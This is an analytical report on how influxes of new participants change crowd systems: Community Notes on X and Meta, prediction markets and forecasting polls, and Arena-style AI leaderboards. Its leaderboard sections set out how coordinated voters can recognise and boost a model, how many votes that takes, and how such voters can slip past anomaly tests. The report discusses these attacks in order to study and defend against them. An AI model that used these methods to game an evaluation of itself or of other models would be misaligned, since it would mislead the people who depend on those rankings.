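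The AI accounts' success with raters suggests that many of their notes are useful, but every note they propose, good or bad, takes up raters' attention. By January 2025, X had collected 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million notes, or about 69 per note. If the number of notes doubled and people rated no more than before, the average would fall to about 34. Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings were generally easier to manipulate, so adding a large number of harmless notes could make the system easier to manipulate too. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, raised a similar concern about low-quality contributions and noted that X had not updated its page on the problem since admitting AI writers.

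Human volunteers may also be losing interest. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* reported signs of fatigue in October 2025, when almost 1.3 million people had enrolled and about 280,000 had written a note. Truong and colleagues report that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Writers whose notes never appear are more likely to stop. If casual raters leave as well, the polarised minority that already rates the most will supply a larger share of the ratings.

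X could reduce the load by limiting how many notes each AI account proposes, or by asking people to rate only the most promising ones. Either choice would give the company more control over what raters see. Some AI writers also receive feedback from the ratings, so a change in the rater pool could influence what they learn to write.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, also warns that notes by AI writers could frame events in similar ways and crowd out minority views, because many AI systems learn from overlapping data. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to admit AI accounts as writers, though people may use AI to help draft notes. Neither policy stops an AI agent from posing as a human rater, and the Board expects such agents to make large networks of accounts easier to run.

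### Meta's expansion

Meta used X's open-source algorithm to build its own version of Community Notes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta launched the program in the United States in 2025 and asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when expanding it. The Board received some confidential figures but no detailed data, so its 2026 opinion draws mainly on research about X.

Meta requires contributors to be adults with accounts more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. It admits eligible people gradually and at random from a waiting list, which slows an influx and breaks up groups that apply together. If 500 people on a list of 50,000 belong to one group and Meta admits 1,000 people from the list, about ten members of the group will get in. But a group that makes up a fifth of the list will make up about a fifth of those admitted.

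The Board was not convinced that these measures were enough. Meta said it had not detected any coordinated manipulation, but the Board cited Truong and colleagues' finding that 5–20% of raters could suppress targeted notes. It also pointed out that a published note stays open to further ratings for two weeks, which gives a group time to take it down. It advised Meta to leave out, at least at first, countries with a history of large disinformation networks, countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and repressive countries with weak civil societies.

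The Board also warned that if two rival majorities share a prejudice against a minority, the algorithm can count that prejudice as consensus across a divide. Every rater may be sincere, so a check for coordination would find nothing wrong. This is most likely where the minority has poor internet access and few contributors, so admitting more of its members could improve the result. The scale might also measure a trivial division. One expert told the Board that contributors could divide over a football star more consistently than over politics, and the algorithm would then look for agreement between the player's fans and critics.

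In September 2026 Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela (Hutchinson, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*, 2026). Venezuela's inclusion is hard to reconcile with the advice on repressive countries. The Board responded that notes were not a sufficient replacement for professional fact-checking and urged Meta to keep both (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

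Meta's American programme has grown quickly. Truong and colleagues note that the company reported about 70,000 users taking part in 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 1.4 million contributors, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026), although the two counts may define contributors differently. Meta also reported more than 50,000 notes. Mündges takes these to be published notes, or about one for every 28 contributors, and expects that people wrote more. Mündges argues that such totals show little about whether the system works. They do not show how many newcomers rate notes, or how often those raters agree with people on the other side.

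## Prices and pooled forecasts: new traders and forecasters

Most forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, unlike raters of community notes, who may never find out. Researchers can therefore check whether extra participants made a pooled forecast more or less accurate.

Public sites pool forecasts in two main ways. In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents serves as a forecast of 60%. People who stake more money move the price more. A forecasting poll such as Metaculus takes a median or weighted average of people's answers, so wealth gives no extra influence.

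### The same hundred newcomers in a market and a poll

Some markets match buyers with sellers. Others sell shares through an automated market maker, a program that holds a stock of "yes" and "no" shares and raises the price of whichever kind people buy. In an experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets run by one such program were more accurate than markets in which traders traded directly with each other.

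Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, describe the program used by Manifold, a site that runs mainly on play money. In a market that opens at 50%, the program keeps *y* × *n* constant, and the price is *n*/(*n* + *y*). If traders spend *x* on yes shares, it follows that

new price = (*n* + *x*)² / ((*n* + *x*)² + *yn*).

Suppose the program holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so the price is 50%. Then 100 newcomers who all think the event has a 90% chance arrive. In a poll on the same question, 300 established forecasters have given answers spread evenly from 30% to 70%.

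| Each newcomer's stake | Market price afterwards | Poll median afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55% | 57% |
| $10 | 80% | 57% |
| $20 | 90% | 57% |

The newcomers stop buying when the price reaches 90%, because they think the contract is worth no more than that. A single newcomer with $1,000 could also have moved the price to 80%, but one extra answer would barely change the poll's median. The poll result would still be 57% even if all the newcomers had answered 99%.

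Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, which helps the site react to news but also favours newcomers, whose forecasts are all recent. If each new forecast counted twice as much as an old one, the median in the example would rise to 63% unless established forecasters updated their answers too.

### Why uninformed traders can make a price more accurate

Advocates of prediction markets have argued for decades that more bettors will make the markets more accurate, as Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) recounts. They say this is true even of bettors who know nothing, because the money those bettors lose pays better-informed traders to correct their mistakes.

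If the event in the example really has a 50% chance, the newcomers who staked $10 each made a bad bet. Their $1,000 bought 1,500 yes shares, which are worth $750 on average. An informed trader can now return the price to 50% by buying 1,500 no shares for $500. These are also worth $750 on average, so the trader's expected gain is $250, which equals the newcomers' expected loss. Without the newcomers, the price would have been right, but nobody could have made money by checking it.

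*Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004; journal version 2009) turns this argument into a mathematical model. The model adds a manipulator who wants the price at a particular level, which the other traders don't know. They allow for the push they expect, so the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the push acts like random trading and makes it more profitable to be well informed. Traders then do more research, and the price can become more accurate on average.

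The model assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and will take any bet with a positive expected profit, but real traders have limited money. If the informed trader in the example had only $100 to spend, the price would fall from 80% to about 74%.

Fees also discourage traders from correcting small errors. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that until April 2025 Kalshi, a large American real-money market, charged traders who accepted an offer 7 cents × *P*(1 − *P*) per contract, where *P* is the price in dollars. At a price of 50 cents the fee was 1.75 cents, so accepting an offer to correct an error of one percentage point would have lost money. Traders who posted their own offers paid no fee, but they risked that nobody would accept them.

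Traders must also wait for their winnings. If newcomers push the price of an event with a 5% chance up to 10%, a "no" share costs 90 cents and pays 95 cents on average. That 5.6% gain is attractive if the outcome will be known next month, but over five years it comes to only 1.1% a year, and most traders could do better elsewhere.

Data from Kalshi support the first half of the argument, that uninformed traders lose money to informed ones. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades and found that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". The traders who post offers profit from these bets, which makes up for their losses to better-informed traders. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* reports that the flow of money from ordinary users to professionals grew sharply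 after the number of users surged in 2024.

The claim that this money makes prices accurate holds less well for unlikely events. Bürgi and colleagues found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, a 5-cent contract pays off only about 2% of the time. Prices otherwise predicted outcomes fairly well, and the overpricing of unlikely events may be shrinking.

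A small minority of traders seems to do most of the correcting of prices in prediction markets. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes an analysis of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion in trades between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts made profits persistently, and their trades accounted for most of the movement of prices to where they later settled. An influx can therefore multiply the number of traders without adding much information.

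### How quickly traders correct a price

Laboratory experiments have given different results on whether manipulators do lasting harm. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post defending the theory, says that two sets of experiments confirmed its predictions. In one, published by Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter in 2006, the other traders compensated for the manipulators' offers and prices were no less accurate. But Porter's later study with Deck and Lin, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price could mislead people who relied on it. The two results are compatible, because the theory requires informed traders with enough money to resist manipulation.

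Rasooly and Rozzi point out that laboratory markets usually consist of students betting on abstract matters, such as the number of balls in an urn. They also recount a field experiment from the 1990s in which Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets on random racehorses. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But horse races end soon, and bettors who have seen many of them may largely agree on what the odds should be.

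Rasooly and Rozzi ran their own experiment on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI and the speed of its development. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly raised the price in each market by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. They chose markets where moving the price cost no more than 200 units of play money, worth $2 as a charitable donation. The average gap between the raised and lowered prices was 10 points at first and still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

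Rasooly and Rozzi's purchases were random and so contained no information, which means fully efficient markets would have erased their effect on prices. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effect lasted partly because traders treat the price as evidence. In their model, traders who adopt the current price as their own belief never correct it. An independent estimate should reduce this effect, and price shocks did fade faster in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus.

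| Markets compared | Share of the shock reversed after a week |
|---|---|
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Question not on Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |
| Less trading than the median in the past 24 hours | 19% |
| At least the median amount of trading in the past 24 hours | 51% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that paid out in dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. On each of the next six days, the raised prices were still higher on average than the lowered ones. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the play-money markets, but the sample was too small to be sure.

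These were single purchases in markets that averaged 27 traders in the main experiment. An influx of people who keep buying could have a larger effect, though a very large jump might make other traders suspicious.

Prices can become less accurate when participants leave. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* (Brown and Yang, 2018) studied more than 13 million betting prices from 271 matches at an annual London tennis tournament between 2008 and 2013. Every other year, the tournament clashes with a major football tournament. In those years, trades were about 18% less frequent before matches and 15% less frequent during them, although the average bet was about the same size. Prices were also significantly less accurate.

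This supports the case for wide participation because the football calendar, not the quality of the tennis odds, changed the size of the crowd. But football may have distracted expert bettors as well as casual ones, so the result does not show whose absence made the odds worse. Brown and Yang also cite earlier studies in which popular tournaments had more biased odds.

### The 2024 American election

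The 2024 presidential election brought an influx of traders to prediction markets. Two months before the vote, a court ruling allowed large commercial markets, and the legal limit on an American's bet in one market rose from $850 to $7 million, according to Jacobin's *Gambling on the Wisdom of Crowds Is a Bad Bet* (2026). The presidential market on Polymarket, a site that takes bets in cryptocurrency, attracted nearly 88,000 participants and $3.68 billion in trades, according to Helen Wu's master's thesis.

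Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 58% chance of winning when most poll-based forecasts suggested a very close race, as Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) recounts. Trump won, but one election is weak evidence that the market was more accurate, because his win was only 1.16 times as likely under a 58% forecast as under a 50% one.

In *Prediction Markets?* (2025), Clinton and Huang looked beyond that race, analysing more than 2,500 political markets from the final five weeks of the campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt favoured the outcome that later occurred, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt was an older, smaller exchange that limited how much each person could stake.

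By this measure the largest crowd did worst, but the platforms offered different bets. Kalshi and especially Polymarket had more bets on things like a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a speech would include a particular word. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that markets of this kind were the least accurate. After allowing for the type of market, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference in accuracy between Kalshi and Polymarket, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than those with less.

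The measure also penalises justified uncertainty. If a platform gives a 67% chance to each of a hundred events and 67 of them happen, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but only 67% count as correct. PredictIt's lead might come from easier questions, its stake limit or its established traders, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

Other evidence favours the largest crowds. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms to see whose prices absorbed new information about the presidential race first. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85% of this price discovery. Kalshi's election market was contributing within weeks of its October launch, so a pool made up largely of newcomers became informative quickly. However, a platform that leads on one heavily traded race may still do badly on hundreds of obscure ones.

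Even in the presidential race, traders left obvious errors uncorrected. The prices of a Trump contract and a Harris contract should add up to $1, but Good Authority reports that they did not on 62 of the last 65 days. Opportunities for riskless profit peaked in the final two weeks, when, according to the theory, informed traders should have removed them. Fees and the difficulty of moving money between platforms may partly explain why the errors persisted.

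The newcomers' backgrounds seem to have had little effect on prices. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that men supplied 97% of the money traded on Kalshi's 2024 election markets and that half of the traders were under 30. The money came from communities that voted nearly three to one against the candidate the market favoured. Yet prices showed no obvious bias that matched the traders' demographics. A trader who bets on a favourite candidate against the evidence loses money, and frequent traders, who supplied 93% of the volume, have the most to lose. Preference labels, by contrast, record what people like, so a lopsided pool of labellers changes the result directly.

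### Forecasts of AI progress

Most of the new money has gone to subjects other than AI. *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Questions about AI also tend to have long horizons, which makes correcting prices less profitable. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets due to close after 2025, noting that very long-run markets may be easier to manipulate. Their results may therefore understate how long a shock would last in a market on AI in 2030.

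Participants in a poll do not have to lock up money for years, but they also cannot earn a trading profit by correcting newcomers' errors. The site's operators cannot use long-range questions to identify accurate newcomers until the answers are known.

Those answers may come late or depend on the wording. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous math problems with million-dollar prizes, in September 2026, and that formal validation could take several years. A question about the solution and a question about the prize could therefore resolve years apart. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus frustrate users with technicalities about what counts. Newcomers who read only the headline may forecast a different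 event from the one that settles the question. When a market resolves on a public leaderboard of AI models, traders must also predict the leaderboard's errors.

Major model releases bring news and new forecasters at the same time. If the median then moves, established forecasters may have changed their minds, or the newcomers' forecasts may have shifted it. A site could distinguish these causes by comparing the full median with the median among people who had forecast before the release. Evidence is thin, and there seems to be no such published comparison for the AI questions on Metaculus or Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi showed that one trader can move a prediction market for weeks, but that result does not measure the effect of an influx.

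Even if newcomers move AI forecasts, the established pool is not always more accurate. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the table, FrontierMath is a test of difficult mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

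| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
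| When AI will solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |

An influx of people who expected faster progress would have improved all of these forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by forecasting geopolitical events, and giving their forecasts extra weight because of that reputation would have made a system's AI forecasts worse.

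The misses are correlated, however, because each depends on how fast AI improves in general. A group that misjudged that speed would err in the same direction on every question. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

AI forecasters are now among the newcomers, and in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Pooling them indiscriminately wastes much of that skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasters with a team of ten human professionals, using a score on which 0 is a tie. A team of the ten best AI forecasters scored −0.26, which was not significantly different from a tie, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The ten-member AI team had scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, so including every AI forecaster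 lowered the score by roughly as much as the best ones had raised it in two years.

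## Pairwise votes: crowd leaderboards that rank AI models

A judgment about which AI model writes the better cover letter cannot be checked against a known outcome, as a forecast can. Public leaderboards therefore rank models by voters' preferences, so the ranking can change when the voters change, even if the models stay the same. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

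### How Arena turns votes into scores

Visitors to Arena compare answers from two models and can vote for either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad. The site chooses the models and hides their names until after the vote, so a model's reputation should not influence the result.

Arena ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise wins and losses into one score per competitor. If *d* is model A's score minus model B's,

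probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises the stronger model's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%, or ten-to-one odds. Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that a decisive vote counts as two wins for the winner, while a tie counts as one win for each side.

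The formula also estimates the gap between models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result implies a lead of about 70 points, so A leads C by about 140 points and should win 69% of votes against it. If new voters then even out the votes between B and C, A's lead over C halves, although nobody has compared A with C.

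An influx can also change the ranking because real preferences do not fit the formula exactly. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, point out that the pairs with the most votes then have the most influence on the scores. A rush of votes on one model can therefore change other models' scores, even if the newcomers share the established voters' preferences. An operator can correct for this by giving less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows more often.

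### How a rater shift changes a lead

If established voters prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, A leads by about 35 rating points. If newcomers then cast 30% of the votes and prefer A only 40% of the time, the overall preference for A falls to 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 40% = 50.5%, and its lead shrinks to about 3.5 points. B takes the lead once the newcomers' share of the votes passes the flip threshold for majority votes, which is one third here.

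In this example, A's lead shrinks by nine tenths, but A keeps its rank. Someone who follows only the ranks would miss the change, and someone who follows the scores might conclude that A had become worse.

### The nano-banana influx

In August 2025 Google tested an unreleased image model on LMArena under the codename nano-banana. Its images spread online, and traffic to the site reportedly rose tenfold that month. LMArena announced that the model had drawn over 5 million votes, more than 2.5 million of them for nano-banana. The model led the image-editing leaderboard by 171 points, the largest lead in the site's history.

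By the formula, a model with that lead beats its nearest rival about 73% of the time. With so many votes, the random error is probably below one point, but the published figures do not show who voted. If newcomers cast 90% of the votes and preferred nano-banana 75% of the time, the lead would be roughly the same even if established voters were evenly split. But established voters may have liked it as much as newcomers did.

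The newcomers' likely bias is also unclear. Many presumably came because they had seen impressive images, which could have made them generous or left them disappointed by anything less impressive. Arena could check by comparing how old and new accounts judged the same pairs of older models that month, but no such comparison seems to have been published for the nano-banana influx.

### Newcomers who reject more answers

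Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) made such a comparison for an earlier period in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so a change in the votes had to come from the voters, their requests or the site.

Newcomers who arrived later were stricter. On the same pair, the chance that their first recorded vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later they arrived. Existing voters also became stricter, by 1.9 points a month, so the pool's standard would have risen even without newcomers. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes. Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of requests barely changed the trend.

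However, when voters in 2024 chose one answer over the other, they chose the stronger model's about two thirds of the time, with no trend from January to August. The statistical uncertainty allows for a change of at most about 2 percentage points in either direction.

This suggests that a change in the pool affects choices between two answers less than it affects judgments of whether an answer is acceptable. But Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people can share, and opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out in the average. The pool also mostly grew gradually. Daily votes did jump from about 5,800 to 7,500 on 7 August 2024, and rejections jumped at the same time.

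More rejections can also shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and the leaderboard counts each tie or rejection as half a win for both sides, as Chen and colleagues did in their ratings. If decisive votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, the stronger model's lead falls from about 75 points to 58. The order stays the same, but a smaller shift could later reverse it.

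Operators can use fixed models to measure this drift. Chen and colleagues used one set of models to estimate the monthly change in rejections, then subtracted that change from another model's results. Across 18 models, this cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Without the correction, 17 of the 18 would have seemed to be getting worse. An operator could use the same method during an influx if it kept some old models in circulation.

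### Careless votes

Random votes pull every result towards 50%. If 10% of votes are random, a 55% preference becomes 54.5%, and a 35-point rating lead falls to about 31. On average, this doesn't change the ranking, but chance can still reorder models with similar scores.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took about 55,000 Arena votes covering 64 models, replaced some with random votes, and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. The model that rose five places had fallen two places with 5% random votes, so the direction of the change was probably luck. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons, which made their ranks less certain to begin with.

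Zhao and colleagues had no estimate of how many real voters are careless. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day vote for a small public leaderboard, held online and at an AI conference in San Francisco. It counted only votes cast after enough time to read both answers, and dropped all votes from browsers that mostly failed this test. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed, so 23% failed. In a second round, 9% failed, and voters passed 161 of 167 attention checks. These figures may not apply to Arena, but they suggest that 10% is a realistic share of careless voters.

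Checking reading time is useful because disagreement between voters is a poor sign of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and writing style. The students were committed, had clear instructions and could take as long as they liked, yet their agreement was often close to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing voters' overall rankings of models instead, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This requires many votes from each person, but newcomers have cast few.

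### When a few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In one Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4.

Both votes were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large influence because, in a Bradley-Terry model, a vote shifts a model's score roughly in proportion to the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the expected one. That difference is −0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and −0.95 for a loss to an opponent the model is expected to beat 95% of the time. Careless newcomers who occasionally pick a weak model's answer over a strong one's can therefore do damage out of proportion to their number.

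Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding votes, reversing them and removing whole models. The table shows how many votes were enough to change first place when removed (Huang and colleagues) or reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues).

| Dataset | Total votes or games | Removals | Reversals |
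|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Web development | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| Images | about 29,850 | 28 | 25 |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |

Both methods use shortcuts to find influential votes, so the true minimum may be lower. It must be lower in the Arena data, because reversing the two votes that Huang and colleagues removed would also have changed the leader.

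MT-bench's ranking was by far the hardest to overturn among the AI datasets. Overturning it required removing 2.7% of the votes, compared with 0.003% for Chatbot Arena. MT-bench used expert judges, who compared answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But it also covered only six models, and rankings with wide gaps between models are harder to overturn, so the expert judges may explain only part of the difference.

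These counts describe the worst possible selection of votes, which an ordinary influx would not produce. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved. Their stricter test, which required one model to overtake another by more than the margin of error, took about 13 times as many changes on average. The two-vote result mainly shows that the top two models were too close to separate, so readers should have treated them as tied.

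Removing a model can change the rankings more than removing votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model in the Arena data, along with the 6% of votes that involved it, 28 of the remaining models changed rank, some by as many as ten places. An operator who retires old models during an influx could mistake the resulting rank changes for a change in the voters.

### How firm current ranks are

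These tests used votes on models from the GPT-4 era, and no one seems to have published a repeat on a 2026 leaderboard. Other evidence suggests that many current ranks are also uncertain. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. The top five models had an average of 27 plausible ranks each.

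*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) found that only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth on Arena in May 2026. By the 400-point formula, the leader would beat the fiftieth model about 57% of the time, though the paper gives 53%.

Neighbouring models on that leaderboard were therefore about one point apart on average. Telling two such models apart reliably would take nearly half a million direct votes between them. Yet a small change in who votes could reorder them, because a model loses about one point if newcomers cast 3% of its votes and prefer it 5 percentage points less often than established voters do.

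Large leads are much harder to erase. Newcomers who preferred the leading model 40% of the time would have to cast about 70% of the votes to erase a 171-point lead.

### Differences by language and age

Moondra and colleagues also examined which voters disagree, using about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted separate rankings by language, language family and type of task, and language made the largest difference. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average between language families. One of the five, Grok-4, came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

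If these differences are real, a wave of visitors from one country could reorder the leaderboard without anyone changing their mind, but the method probably exaggerates them. Moondra and colleagues ranked groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models. With so little data, a model can win or lose all its comparisons by luck and get an extreme score. They also mostly tested each group's ranking on the same votes that had produced it, which favours small groups.

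The estimate that between two thirds and 72% of decisive votes cancel each other out is weaker evidence of a divided public than it sounds. If one model beats another by 64 votes to 36, then 36 votes on each side cancel, which is 72% of the total. Models this closely matched would produce that figure even if all voters had the same tastes but asked different questions. Arena often pairs models of similar strength, which makes cancellation more common.

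The survey platform Prolific tries to control who votes. In its HUMAINE project, people talk to two unnamed models about whatever matters to them, then compare them on qualities such as trust and communication style and pick an overall winner. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, recruited across 22 demographic groups, judged 28 models, with the results weighted to match census data. Age made the largest difference, shifting models by 2.8 places on average, according to Paper Notes' summary of the research.

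Yet Prolific reported from a later run, with 23,707 people and 51 models, that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. Both findings can be true if scores are close together. When votes are split almost evenly, a one-percentage-point shift in preference moves a score by about 7 points, enough to pass several models on a crowded leaderboard. Age and similar traits could therefore be almost useless for predicting one person's vote but still affect the ranks.

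HUMAINE's quotas cannot correct for traits the project does not balance, and a study of two mainly English-speaking countries provides little evidence about language. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells access to the kind of sample it contrasts with "whoever shows up to vote" elsewhere.

### How many coordinated votes move a rank

Hiding the models' names protects a leaderboard only if voters cannot tell which model wrote an answer. Voters who can recognise a model can vote for it every time, however good or bad its answers are. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated the effect of such voting in simulations based on about 1.7 million past Arena votes.

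Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and about 3,100 votes, usually fewer than 1,000. Moving one by as many as four places took up to about 3,800. Models at the bottom had fewer votes, so 126 to 259 more could move them one place. For comparison, 1,000 votes is 0.02% of the 5 million that nano-banana attracted. Arena's developers said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

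A large influx of honest voters can make such manipulation harder because a coordinated group must outweigh more votes. It can also make the group harder to notice, since a burst of new accounts no longer looks unusual.

### Defences and their cost to honest voters

Arena already used bot detection and rate limits when the study began, and its developers worked with the research team to add further defences, including logins. The team measured each defence by how much it would raise the cost of an attack:

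cost = accounts needed × cost per account + requests × cost per request + fixed cost.

Without defences, one account is enough and requests are almost free. The team put the remaining fixed cost at about $440.

Rate limits force a coordinated voter to use more accounts. Because the site picks the models, the voter must send many requests before the target appears. Moving the fifth-placed model up one place took 322 votes but about 18,000 requests, so a limit of 100 requests per account would raise the number of accounts needed from one to 180. The limit would also affect honest people who vote often. Setting it at the median user's level, which the team suggests as a simple option, would restrict almost half of users.

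Requiring logins makes it harder for an attacker to create many accounts, since each one needs a separate email address, phone number or social media profile. Most honest visitors already have one of these. But some may stay away or ask different questions once they lose their anonymity, so requiring logins can also change the pool of votes.

Another option is to ignore repeated requests or give them less weight. The team estimates that this would add about $2.20 to the cost of each request, or roughly $40,000 for the 18,000 requests in the example. This option would be less effective against a developer promoting its own model, because a developer can recognise its model's answers more easily than outsiders can.

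Anomaly tests flag voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. The proposed test calculates how probable a person's votes would be if they shared the preferences of past honest voters. It then simulates many honest voters and flags the person if at most about 1% of them have votes as unusual. In simulations, the test caught attackers who always supported their target and otherwise voted at random, but not those who followed the public ranking in their other votes.

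To catch the second group, the team tried publishing slightly altered scores. Attackers who copied the altered ranking then voted differently from honest voters, who judged the answers themselves. Larger alterations improved detection but made the public ranking less accurate, a serious drawback on a leaderboard where models are often only a point apart.

Even a perfectly calibrated test would flag about 1,000 out of 100,000 honest voters. During an influx it could flag many more, because it compares newcomers with the old pool. Honest newcomers who ask questions in a language few earlier voters used may have different preferences, and the test could flag their votes as manipulation. An operator could reduce this risk by comparing newcomers with other voters who use the same language, if there are enough of them.

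### Who gains from a higher rank

A high rank brings a developer publicity and customers, and there are ways to improve it without fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores rewards luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. On a leaderboard as crowded as Arena's was in May 2026, that could raise a model around 20 places. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. With three versions, the expected advantage would fall to about 8 points. Several members of the team work for Cohere,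 which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and based their findings on data covering 2 million votes.

Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. They could use this data to train models that appeal to the site's voters. If the voters change, a model tuned to the old voters may fall further in the rankings than one that was not.

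LMArena also has commercial interests, since it began selling evaluations to companies, including the developers whose models it ranks. It has a reason to police its votes because it benefits from a reputation for accuracy, but it also benefits from large crowds and good relations with its customers.

Betting also gives people outside the industry a motive to recruit voters. Traders who hold contracts on which model will lead a public ranking can profit from a change of first place even if neither model has improved. Their motive is strongest when the lead is narrow just before a contract settles, which is also when they need the fewest votes to change the leader.

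## From ratings to reward: how a changed rater pool reaches a trained model

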